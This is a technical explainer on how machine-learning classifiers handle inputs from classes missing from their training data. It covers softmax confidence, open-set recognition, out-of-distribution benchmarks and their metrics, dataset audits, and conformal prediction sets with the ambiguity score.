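# How classifiers abstain, or fail to, on classes missing from their training data

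## Classifiers, abstention and the problem of an unseen class

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it may assign photographs to dog breeds, sound recordings to spoken words, or rows of measurements to diagnoses. Developers collect examples, label each one with its correct class, and run a training procedure that fits the classifier to them. After training, an ordinary classifier returns one of its classes for every input, including inputs that belong to none of them. Some classifiers can also abstain, which means they return no class.

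A known class has labelled examples in the training data, while a novel class has none and appears only once the classifier is in use. Every label available to the classifier is wrong for an input from a novel class, so the only correct response is to abstain. It is difficult to make a classifier abstain on these inputs without also abstaining on a large share of the inputs it could have labelled correctly.

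### Why the output stays inside the list

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical study of systems that can decline to answer, treats a classifier as a device for answering one question from a finite set of answers. For the question "Which breed of dog is in this picture?" the set might be husky, Labrador, dachshund and retriever. In Schuster's worked example, each training example pairs two measurements of a tumour, the smallest perimeter of a cell nucleus and the proportion of concave points, with the label "malignant" or "benign". Training means choosing a function f that maps the space of possible inputs, X, to the set of labels, Y. The developer chooses a family of candidate functions, such as all the straight lines that divide the plane of measurements in two, and an algorithm searches the family for the function that mislabels the fewest training examples.

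This procedure does not account for objects outside the two classes. The function assigns a label in Y to every point of X, however far that point lies from the training examples, and the count of mistakes covers only examples whose true label is in Y. If a technician enters the measurements of a speck of dust by mistake, the classifier still outputs "malignant" or "benign".

### Random forests and convolutional networks

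A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of tests on its measured features. For example, it might test whether the proportion of concave points is above 0.15 and, if so, whether the perimeter is above some other value. Each result leads down a branch, and the last branch ends in a leaf that carries a class label. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, combined many such trees. He grew each tree on a fresh random draw from the training set, which leaves out about a third of the examples, and had the algorithm choose each split from a small random group of features. The trees therefore differ, and many of their mistakes cancel out. Each tree casts one vote, and the forest returns the class with the most votes. On a data set of printed letters with 26 classes, single trees had an error rate of about 19.8 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for a forest of 100 trees. The fraction of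 trees that vote for a class is its vote share. If 83 trees out of 100 vote "malignant" and 17 vote "benign", the vote shares are 0.83 and 0.17. Breiman took a wide gap between the vote shares of the right class and its nearest rival as a sign of a confident classification.

A convolutional network classifies images using features it learns from the pixels. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of numbers, set by training, that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the grid by the pixels beneath it and adds up the products, which yields a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The same filter applies at every location, so it detects its pattern anywhere in the picture (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The network has many successive layers of filters. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) gives edges as an example of what the early layers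 extract and car headlights as an example for the later ones. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe intermediate layers that combine edges into motifs and motifs into parts of objects. The final layer produces one number, called a logit, for each known class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a picture gives logits of 4 for husky, 2 for Labrador and 1 for dachshund, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 64.7. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, which sum to one apart from rounding.

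Suppose a second picture gives logits of 1, −1 and −2. Each logit is three lower than for the first picture, which indicates less evidence for every breed. The softmax probabilities are the same, however, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. The largest of them, the maximum softmax probability, is a common confidence score, and here it is 0.84 for both pictures.

Vote shares and softmax probabilities both divide a total of one among the known classes and leave nothing for "none of these". With two classes, the larger share is always at least one half. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, attribute much of the problem to the closed nature of the softmax layer. In their illustrations, a network trained on a large collection of photographs classified a picture of rocks as "baseball" and a fish that belonged to none of its classes as "hammerhead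 shark".

### Closed and open worlds

In a closed world, every input the classifier receives belongs to a class in its training data. Developers usually measure accuracy under this condition, because they split one labelled collection into training and test sets that contain the same classes. In an open world, some inputs belong to classes missing from the training data. The same program can work in either world, depending on where people use it. A classifier trained on four dog breeds works in a closed world when it sorts the archive of a kennel club that has only those breeds. On a phone, it works in an open world, because sooner or later someone will give it a picture of something else, such as a cat.

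Bendale and Boult observed that most recognition systems are built on the assumption that their designers know all the categories in advance. That assumption can become false over time. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose group at Oregon State University has worked on the problem for years, gives the example of chest X-rays, where COVID was a new disease for any system built around an older list of diagnoses (Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*). The resulting task has several names, including open set recognition and the "open category problem". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) divides it into two parts, classifying inputs from known classes accurately and detecting and rejecting the rest.

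Adding an "other" class and training on examples of it helps with inputs the developer can foresee, but Bendale and Boult object that no training set can contain all possible examples of unknown objects. If the "other" class of a dog-breed classifier consists of cats and horses, the classifier has had no training on foxes, and no one can say in advance whether it will label a fox "other" or "husky".

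### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

A classifier may have reason to abstain when an input fits several known classes or none. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) base their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, on this distinction. They describe an abstaining system as a predictor, which proposes a label, and a rejector, which decides whether to accept it. Ambiguity rejection applies in regions where the predictor cannot recover the true relation between inputs and labels. Often the classes overlap there, so two inputs with the same measurements can have different labels, and more training data of the same kind will not separate them. Novelty rejection applies when a test input is too dissimilar to anything in the training data. The causes listed in the survey include gaps in the training set, broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the classifier, and gradual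 change in the world since training.

Schuster makes the same distinction, using the terms "ambiguity abstention" and "outlier abstention". (Older papers write "distance rejection" for novelty and sometimes "confusion rejection" for ambiguity.) A dog whose size suggests a retriever and whose coat suggests a Labrador is ambiguous, while a cat is an outlier. She distinguishes the two by whether finding them requires the training labels. Finding an outlier doesn't, because it depends only on where the new input lies in relation to the old ones, but finding an ambiguous input does. A rejector that screens inputs before the predictor runs is therefore suitable mainly for novelty, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, while ambiguity rejection generally needs information from the predictor.

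Recent experiments also distinguish the two. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) covers models that take both pictures and text. One of its prompts lists ten classes, from airplane to truck, and the model should answer "unknown" if the picture shows none of them. Another prompt states that the picture belongs to one of the ten, and the model should answer "unknown" only if the picture is too ambiguous to classify with confidence.

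The oldest theory of abstention gives little reason to expect that a classifier designed to reject ambiguous inputs will also reject inputs from an unseen class. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces that theory to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule is to abstain when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, and it is optimal if the probabilities are right. But those probabilities sum to one across the known classes, so the rule assumes that one of these classes is correct and measures doubt about which one.

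Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs leave a classifier undecided, with votes or probabilities spread thinly over many classes, and that a threshold on the softmax probability helps, but only weakly. The 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown* makes the same point in its abstract: "uncertain is not unknown". A fox, for example, may have pointed ears, a long muzzle and thick fur, which all count towards "husky" and against "dachshund", so the classifier can give a confident wrong answer.

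Novelty rejection also differs somewhat from detecting a novel class. Schuster imagines a classifier whose training pictures were all taken in summer. A husky in the snow may be an outlier even though "husky" is one of its classes. The opposite case is more troublesome for abstention. A breed that is not among the classes but looks much like one that is may lie close to the training examples, so a distance-based rejector accepts it.

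Authors in this field use "ambiguity" in several technical senses. Hendrickx and colleagues use it broadly, to include errors that arise because the model is too simple, even where the classes do not overlap. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, applies it to the labels that people give to training examples, which may be ambiguous when the task has no clear answer. Other authors tie it to conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, who work with two classes, treat a set that contains both labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection. The Oregon State experiments of 2016 and 2017 used an ambiguity score, a number that grows with the size of the set. In what follows, "ambiguity" on its own means that an input fits several known classes, and "ambiguity score" means the number.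 An input can have a high ambiguity score without being ambiguous in this sense, because a conformal predictor may return many labels for a novel input that fits none of them.

### An insect that is not on the list

Biologists judge the health of freshwater streams partly by the insects that live in them, since the mix of species indicates which pollutants have been in the water. The US Environmental Protection Agency runs an annual survey for which experts must identify each specimen at least to genus, which is slow work. Dietterich (2017) describes in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* how his group trained a classifier to identify the insects from photographs. The training images covered 54 taxonomic groups, including most of the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies of the Pacific Northwest, and the classifier was about 90 percent accurate on those groups.

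The researchers then considered the other things a net brings up from a stream bed, including leaves, twigs, worms and insects from outside the 54 groups. Training had divided the space of possible images into 54 regions with no gaps between them, so the classifier would assign every leaf and unlisted insect to one of the 54 groups. They tried having it abstain when its confidence was low. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected more than 20 percent of the images from the 54 groups and accepted more than 20 percent of all other images.

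In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 images, 600 show insects from the listed groups and 400 do not. With an error rate of 20 percent on each set, the classifier would discard 120 of the 600 and accept 80 of the 400. One in seven entries in the final count would then be a leaf, a worm or the wrong insect, recorded as a species that biologists use to assess pollution. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich said there were about 76,000 freshwater insect species worldwide and 1,200 in the United States, and called the classifier "not usable" until someone had dealt with the novel classes.

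A longer list of classes reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Deep learning powered real-time identification of insects using citizen science data* (2023) presents InsectNet, which distinguishes 2,526 insect species with an accuracy above 96 percent, but its developers still added methods that let it abstain. The problem also occurs in general-purpose vision-language models, which can produce any name or say that they do not know. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, includes an expert review of about 20 selected images that such models had tried to identify. The review concentrated on insects that the expert could place confidently only at a higher level, such as family, but for which the model had named a species. One model answered *Ponometia candefacta*, a known moth species, while the expert thought the insect belonged to a different genus, *Elaphria*,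 or to an undescribed species.

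## How tests with unseen classes are built and scored

A test of abstention measures how well a classifier's responses distinguish inputs from known classes from inputs from novel ones. The known inputs come from the labelled collection the developer already has. Researchers get the novel inputs either by removing a class from that collection before training or by bringing in inputs from a different source afterwards.

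### Withholding a class

Suppose a collection contains photographs of ten dog breeds. The experimenter makes one breed, say the husky, the withheld class by removing every husky from the training data. The experimenter must also remove huskies from the calibration examples, the labelled examples that a developer keeps out of training and uses to set the threshold for abstaining. The experimenter then trains a classifier on the other nine breeds and tests it on new pictures of all ten. The classifier should abstain on huskies and label the other breeds correctly. Because the result depends on which breed is withheld, the experimenter repeats the procedure with other breeds, either taking each in turn or drawing them at random.

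Burns, Boyer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Activity Recognition with Deep Triplet Embeddings*, tested programs that recognise physical activities from wearable motion sensors. They used three data sets, with 7, 12 and 18 activities. In each of five rounds, they removed a random 30 percent of the activities from training, the same ones for every method, and then tested on all the activities. The largest data set includes eating soup, pasta, chips and a sandwich, which produce much the same motion at the wrist. If a round withholds soup but keeps pasta, the sensor readings contain little to distinguish soup as new, so a low score can come from the data as well as from the classifier.

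A class used as novel in a test must be removed from both the model's training data and the examples that define what is normal for the detector. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector that scores documents by their distance from the bulk of the training examples. The test measured AUROC, which is 1 when a detector ranks every novel input as stranger than every known one and 0.5 when it ranks them at random. With memos as the novel class, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, far worse than chance. The model had trained on memos, and the detector's examples of normal documents also included them, so it correctly ranked them as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The same procedure gave 0.891 for forms, 0.888 for resumes and 0.818 for scientific documents, so even a correct test's result varies noticeably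 with the choice of class.

### Near and far tests

The other design needs no retraining. The experimenter gives a finished classifier inputs from a different source than its training data. Researchers call both these inputs and withheld classes "out-of-distribution", or OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark that many of them use. One test in the benchmark starts with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The test gives the classifier a far group of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery, and a near group of photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles.

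In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, near inputs differ from the training data only in class, while far inputs also differ obviously in style. Withholding a class usually produces a near test, because its pictures come from the same cameras and collection as those of the known classes. To abstain on a withheld husky, the classifier must respond to something about the dog. In a far test, the input might be a white digit on a black background, which a detector trained on photographs can reject by its colour, contrast and texture alone. Success on a far test is good evidence that a system will catch a wrong file or a broken camera, but weak evidence that it will notice a breed missing from its training data.

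The boundary between near and far is partly a convention. Zhang and colleagues grouped the data sets for CIFAR-10 by content. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, they found content too ambiguous and instead grouped the data sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Detectors therefore do worse on the near ImageNet group by construction.

Far inputs are also hard for some methods. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed 3.1 million small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. In one of their four tasks, the classifier learns 12 varieties of wheat. Its near inputs are other foods, its far inputs are objects such as glass and stones from the same machine, and its "extreme" inputs are ordinary photographs from public collections. The researchers set each threshold to accept 95 percent of known inputs. Averaged over the tasks,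 the best of 22 detectors wrongly accepted 36 percent of near inputs, 20 percent of far ones and almost none of the extreme ones. With the maximum softmax probability, the figures were 69, 61 and 57 percent, so classifiers trained on grains and nuts were often confident about unrelated photographs.

### Turning scores into results

Most of these methods compute an uncertainty score for each input and abstain when the score exceeds a threshold. Methods that use a confidence score instead abstain when it falls below the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random known one, with ties counting as half. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95 percent, is the share of novel inputs the classifier accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of known inputs.

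Take ten pictures of known breeds, with uncertainty scores of 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 27, 40 and 70, and ten pictures of novel breeds, with scores of 20, 35, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 75, 80 and 90. There are 100 ways to pair a known picture with a novel one. The known picture has the higher score in 11 of these pairs, and seven of the 11 involve the picture that scored 70. The novel picture wins the other 89, so the AUROC is 0.89, which most readers would call good. Three possible thresholds give these results:

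| Abstain above | Known pictures accepted | Novel pictures wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 70 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With only ten known pictures, the classifier must accept all of them to reach 95 percent. It then also accepts 70 percent of the unknown pictures, which is its FPR@95. Most of these errors come from having to accept one odd picture of a known breed. If a developer is willing to reject one known picture in ten, the false positive rate falls to 20 percent.

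An AUROC of 0.89 does not indicate which row to choose, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and so cannot supply a threshold. If a new camera adds 30 to each of the 20 scores, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold of 40 now makes the classifier abstain on seven of the ten known pictures. Calibration examples from the new camera would be enough to reset the threshold so that the classifier accepts a chosen share of known inputs, but the share of novel inputs it accepts remains unknown until somebody collects novel inputs.

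A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the ratio of novel to known inputs. If novel inputs count as the positives, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on novel inputs, and recall is the share of novel inputs on which the classifier abstains. At a threshold of 40, the classifier abstains on eight novel pictures and one known one, which gives a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 8/9, or 0.89. With ten times as many known pictures and the same spread of scores, it would abstain on ten known ones, and precision would drop to 8/18, or 0.44, while AUROC and FPR@95 would not change. Dhamija, Günther and Boult also objected to the measure in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), because when they plotted precision-recall curves for several algorithms from an online advertising contest, the one with the largest area was the best at almost no level of recall.

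None of these measures shows whether the classifier labels known inputs correctly. Dhamija and colleagues therefore proposed the open-set classification rate curve. For each threshold, it plots the correct classification rate, the share of known inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly, against the false positive rate, the share of novel inputs that it accepts. If the classifier above accepts nine of the ten known pictures and gives one of those nine the wrong breed, its correct classification rate is 0.8 at a false positive rate of 0.2. At the end of the curve, the classifier accepts every input, so its correct classification rate equals its ordinary accuracy. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and showed it 10,032 characters from the Devanagari script. With a threshold on the softmax probability, it classified 90 percent of the digits correctly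 while accepting 10 percent of the characters. When they tightened the threshold until it accepted 1 percent of the characters, it classified only 8 percent of the digits correctly.

Krumpl and colleagues consider a loss of 5 percent of good produce too high for a sorting plant, so they also report the false positive rate with 99 percent of known inputs accepted. At that threshold, their best detector let through 55 percent of near inputs, compared with 36 percent when it accepted 95 percent of known inputs. Estimating these rates precisely requires a large test set. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that, with a fixed threshold and n novel inputs, the standard error of the false positive rate is at most 1/(2√n). That is about 2 percentage points for the 655 images in their test and 16 for the ten pictures in the example.

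### The RVL-CDIP audit

When known and novel inputs come from different sources, a high AUROC may reflect the difference in source. An audit by Larson and Leach (October 2026), *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, measured how large this effect can be. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying documents, has 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and resume. Larson and Leach tested classifiers for these categories on two further sets, which they had gathered from a public document archive and from web searches. One contains 2,915 documents of novel types, including court filings and sheet music. The other contains 1,002 documents that belong to the known categories but are mostly recent and unrelated to tobacco.

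They first compared the original test pages with the novel documents, and then the new documents of known types with the same novel documents. The second comparison holds the source constant, so only the type of document separates the two groups. They used two confidence scores, the maximum softmax probability and the energy score, which combines the logits without first turning them into shares of one. They also converted every page to greyscale, because colour alone would have identified the novel documents. These are the AUROC values for five of the models:

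| Model | Input | Old pages against novel: softmax | Old pages against novel: energy | New pages against novel: softmax | New pages against novel: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | image | 0.874 | 0.875 | 0.624 | 0.600 |
| Donut | image | 0.909 | 0.960 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| BERT | text | 0.859 | 0.845 | 0.841 | 0.858 |
| LayoutLMv3 | text and image | 0.893 | 0.907 | 0.827 | 0.838 |
| SigLIP 2 | image, no RVL-CDIP training | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.916 | 0.820 |

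The AUROC of all five convolutional networks in the study fell to between 0.594 and 0.673 on the second comparison, not far above chance. For the models that read only text and its position on the page, it changed by at most 0.03. Larson and Leach conclude that the image models had learned what old scans look like and were confident about any page that looked like one. Most RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code from the litigation. When Larson and Leach erased these codes from the test pages, the image models' AUROC on the first comparison fell by 0.023 to 0.081. This supports their conclusion, since the networks had relied partly on the codes to tell known documents from novel ones.

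SigLIP 2, which matches pictures with text, shows the opposite pattern under the softmax score. It labels only about 54 percent of the old pages correctly and gives them low confidence scores, so they are hard to tell from novel documents. Confidence here falls as pages get harder for the model, whatever makes them hard.

No model trained on RVL-CDIP was reliable enough to use. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of the new documents of known types, the best of 13 models still accepted 59.5 percent of the novel documents. The audit also shows that confidence scores with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a single threshold. For a model called LayoutLM, four confidence scores had AUROCs within 0.011 of each other on the first comparison, but the share of novel documents accepted at the 95 percent threshold ranged from 58 to 83 percent.

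### Overlap and wrong labels

A test set of "novel" inputs often contains known classes. Krumpl and colleagues describe two ways this happens with ImageNet. A supposedly novel category may coincide with a known one, as "hayfield" does with "hay", or a known object may appear by accident, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. If a detector accepts the aeroplane as known, the test wrongly counts an error. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 2,500 overlapping images from two of the collections in their CIFAR-10 test for this reason. Larson and Leach found the same fault in novel sets that other groups had built for RVL-CDIP. Those groups had counted receipts and business cards as novel, although the "budget" category includes receipts and "resume" includes business cards. They could not have known this because RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of the categories.

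If the known set contains images that show none of the known classes, the test penalises a detector for correctly rejecting them. Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for such images among the 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that an earlier review had left without a valid class. Their annotators found that 962 did show one of the 1,000 classes, could not settle 980, and found that 655 showed something outside those classes. One of these 655 showed a Denison barb, a small fish, but was labelled "electric ray".

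Rozumnyi and colleagues used the 655 images as a separate test. They ran a strong classifier, EVA-02, with 21 detectors and reported the best result for each data set. The FPR@95 was 1.2 percent on a collection of plant photographs, 16.9 percent on NINCO (a set its makers had checked by hand for known classes), and 65.0 percent on the new images. The AUROC on the new images was 84.2 percent, slightly higher than on another ImageNet test where the FPR@95 was 48.2 percent, so which of these two tests looks harder depends on the measure. The 65.0 percent figure is for hard cases, because every one of these images had already passed a human check as a member of a known class. An average novel photograph would be easier to reject.

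In the RVL-CDIP audit, about 10.5 percent of all labels were wrong, with errors in both the training and test data. Retraining on corrected labels raised the image models' AUROC on new documents by 0.077 to 0.096, to at most 0.787. AUROC rose because the retrained models' confidence increased more on known documents than on novel ones.

### Tuning and averages

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as the threshold. A developer who tunes them on the novel class in the test is using information that won't be available when a truly new class arrives. Zhang and colleagues name several earlier papers whose settings were chosen on the test data. Their own benchmark reserves separate novel classes for tuning, for example 20 categories that never appear in the CIFAR-10 test. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results is a milder version of the same problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues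 could reasonably do this because they wanted to show that even the best of 21 detectors fails on their images, but a developer who has to choose in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

An average can hide a high error rate on a single unseen class. The detector that let through 20 percent of far inputs on average in the food-sorting tests accepted 90.6 percent of wood pellets and 57.6 percent of cigarette butts when the known classes were types of almond. Among near inputs, it accepted 93.4 percent of rye flakes. Krumpl and colleagues find some of its errors understandable because peanuts resemble almonds, but a person could easily tell a wood pellet from an almond. A plant with wood pellets in its supply needs to know the acceptance rate for wood pellets, so a useful report gives results for each class.

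### Classes that a pretrained model has already met

Both designs assume that the experimenter controls all the data a classifier is trained on. But developers of current image classifiers usually take a model already trained on a very large collection and adapt it to their own classes. If huskies are left out of the adaptation data, they may still have been in the original collection.

Krumpl and colleagues point out that ImageNet-OOD, a recent test set of 637 novel classes, comes from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that many modern models are pretrained on. Those models may have been trained on similar images, which would inflate their scores. The corrected memo experiment has a related weakness. According to Larson and Leach, its base model, LayoutLMv3, was pretrained on the tobacco litigation archive, which is also the source of the standard tobacco benchmarks. The model had probably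 been trained on many memos before Balachandran deleted the labelled ones.

*OODBench* (2026) argues that novelty can no longer be defined by unseen categories for models that learn from pictures and captions on the web. Rozumnyi and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They tested eight such models, using the best of seven scores for each. When given only the names of the 1,000 known classes, the models wrongly accepted an average of 77.8 percent of the 655 images. The average fell to 13.8 percent when the researchers added the correct names of the novel classes as alternatives. This suggests that the models could already recognise most of the objects and lacked only the option of naming them, though the method is not a usable detector because nobody has those names in advance.

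In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) define novelty separately for each model. They paired 30,752 images with 553 short phrases and measured how closely each of 37 models matched an image to its phrase. A concept counts as recognised if the match exceeds a set threshold. Only about 5 percent of unrelated background images reach that threshold with any of the phrases. Recognition ranged from 1.3 to 79.8 percent across the models, so the same picture can be familiar to one model and novel to another. Later models were not consistently better. Those released in 2024 averaged 74.6 percent, and those released in 2025 averaged 72.5 percent. However, a weak match does not prove that a concept was missing from a model's training data, because the model may have been trained on it and learned it badly.

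New photographs avoid part of the problem. No model had been trained on the images from the sorting machine before Krumpl and colleagues published them, and large pretrained models had no clear advantage on them. But wheat and almonds appear in many other pictures, so a pretrained model may still have learned a withheld class from those.

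## Prediction sets and the ambiguity score

AUROC and FPR@95 suit methods that give each input a single uncertainty score. The Oregon State experiments instead used the ambiguity score, which is computed from the sets of labels that conformal prediction returns, with an empty set counting as abstention.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the steps:

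1. Train the classifier on part of the labelled data and keep the rest as calibration examples.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a label looks strange for an input. A simple choice is one minus the label's softmax probability.
3. Compute the score of the correct label for each calibration example, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. With n calibration examples and an accuracy constraint of 1 − α, multiply (n + 1) by (1 − α) and round up. The score at that position in the list is the threshold.
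5. For a new input, score every known class and return each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

For example, a developer with 99 calibration pictures of four dog breeds and a 95 percent constraint takes the 95th score in the list. If that score is 0.70, the set for a new picture contains every breed with a probability of at least 0.30. A picture with probabilities of 0.55 for husky, 0.35 for Labrador, 0.06 for dachshund and 0.04 for retriever gets the set {husky, Labrador}. A picture with 0.84 for husky gets {husky}, and one with probabilities of 0.29, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20 gets the empty set.

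The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint probability. If it holds and no scores tie, the true label's score for a new picture is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the 99 calibration scores. It falls in the first 95 places with probability 0.95, and in those cases the set contains the true label. This holds for any classifier and any score, but a poor score produces large sets. If the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of about 95 percent of the labels. The guarantee does not extend to a novel class, because its label is not on the list.

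The 95 percent is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one calibration set, the true coverage (the probability that a prediction set contains the correct label) may be higher or lower. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) gives a formula for the standard deviation of the true coverage, which comes to about 2 percentage points with 99 calibration examples and 0.7 with 999.

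The constraint also holds only on average over classes. If 95 percent of the dogs are huskies, a predictor that always returns {husky} meets the constraint and misses every other breed. *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds* (Fern, Dietterich and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that avoids this by computing a separate threshold for each class from that class's calibration examples.

### Three nonconformity scores

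In the final step described in *Toward Explainable Uncertainty*, a set of slides by Fern and Dietterich from the Oregon State project, a label stays in the set if at least 5 percent of the calibration scores are stranger than the label's own score. This is the same rule as the threshold, apart from the small correction in step 4. The slides define a score for each of three kinds of classifier, using an example with the known classes human, animal and hybrid.

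The first classifier gives an input the label of its nearest training example. The score for a label is the distance to the closest example with that label, divided by the distance to the closest example with any other label. This ratio appears in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007). Suppose the closest human is at distance 2, the closest animal at 4 and the closest hybrid at 6. The scores are 2/4 = 0.5 for human, 4/2 = 2 for animal and 6/2 = 3 for hybrid. At distances of 20, 40 and 60 the scores would be the same, so an input far from all the training data can look as normal as one close to it.

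For a random forest, a label's score is one minus its share of the votes. In the slides, five trees vote animal, hybrid, human, hybrid and human. Animal gets one vote, so its score is 4/5, while human and hybrid get two each and score 3/5. The prediction set is {human, hybrid} at a threshold of 0.6 and empty at 0.5.

For a neural network, a label's score is the largest output for any other label divided by the output for that label. The example has outputs of 0.8 for hybrid, 0.15 for animal and 0.05 for human. Hybrid scores 0.15/0.8, or 0.19. Animal scores 0.8/0.15, or 5.3, and human scores 0.8/0.05, or 16.

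The choice of score affects whether the predictor can abstain. With the network ratio, the network's first choice scores at most 1 and every other label scores at least 1, so the correct label scores at least 1 whenever the network mislabels a calibration example. If the network mislabels more than 5 percent of the calibration examples, a 95 percent constraint puts the threshold at 1 or higher. Every set then contains the network's first choice, so no input can get an empty set. If the network mislabels clearly fewer than 5 percent, the threshold falls below 1, and some sets can be empty but none can contain two labels. The nearest-neighbour ratio behaves the same way. Both results assume a single threshold for all classes.

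The vote share has no such switch at 5 percent. A forest with ten known classes might mislabel 10 percent of its calibration examples and still have a threshold of 0.6, because the correct label often gets a good share of the votes even when it loses. This forest returns an empty set whenever no class gets 40 percent of the votes. But if "husky" gets 90 percent of the votes for a fox, the forest returns {husky}, however much the fox differs from the training data.

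Scores differ in a similar way on known classes. According to *How Nonconformity Functions and Difficulty of Datasets Impact the Efficiency* (2021), a score of one minus the label's probability gives fewer labels on average, while a margin score, which compares a label's probability with that of the most probable other label, gives more sets with exactly one label. Single-label sets are good when every input belongs to a known class, but they are the worst result for a novel class because they look like confident answers.

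### Defining the ambiguity score

A predictor can meet any accuracy constraint by returning all the labels every time. Fern and Dietterich therefore set a second goal, which is to keep ambiguity as low as possible while meeting the constraint. For K known classes, the ambiguity score of a set is

(number of labels in the set − 1) / (K − 1).

| Labels in the set | Score with 3 known classes | Score with 10 known classes |
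|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | – | 1 |

The empty set always scores −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of known classes. Fern and colleagues treat this set as the ideal output for a novel class, so the ideal mean score on novel inputs is −0.5 with three known classes and −0.11 with ten.

### What the mean leaves out

An empty set and a two-label set have ambiguity scores of equal size and opposite sign. A predictor that returns each of them for half of the novel inputs has a mean score of zero, even though it abstains half the time. A predictor that never abstains and gives every novel input one wrong label has the same mean. With ten known classes, one set containing all ten labels cancels nine empty sets. A mean near zero therefore does not show that the classifier was confident in single labels.

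This cancellation requires empty sets and two-label sets to occur together. That cannot happen with either ratio score and a single threshold, so a mean of zero then implies single labels, apart from ties. It can happen when the predictor uses vote shares or a separate threshold for each class. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) gives an example with three overlapping classes in a plane and a separate threshold for each. When each class must have 80 percent coverage, inputs in one region get empty sets. At 90 percent this region is smaller, and inputs in another region get several labels. At 95 percent the empty region is gone.

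Means are also not comparable between data sets with different numbers of classes. With three known classes, a mean of −0.05 requires at least 10 percent of the sets to be empty, and with ten it requires at least 45 percent. With the 54 insect groups of Dietterich's stream survey, a predictor that abstained every time would reach only −0.019. On a graph with an axis from 0 to 1, that is hard to tell from a predictor that never abstains.

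A simple remedy for these problems is to report the share of empty sets next to the mean. *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings* (2023) lists this share as a separate measure, along with the average set size and the share of sets with several labels. In *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) define a criterion that averages only the number of labels beyond the first in each set, so an empty set cannot offset a large one. They break ties in favor of the higher share of empty sets.

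A large set can also warn that an input is unfamiliar. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, multiply each nonconformity score by a factor computed from the logits. The factor tends to be large for familiar inputs, which pushes wrong labels above the threshold, and small for unfamiliar ones, so more labels stay in the set. In their illustration, a brain scan shown to a classifier of everyday photographs gets a much larger set than it would under a standard score. Larger sets raise the mean ambiguity score on novel inputs, whereas abstaining lowers it. A predictor that gives large sets for some novel inputs and empty sets for others could therefore have the same mean as one whose set sizes do not change on novel inputs.

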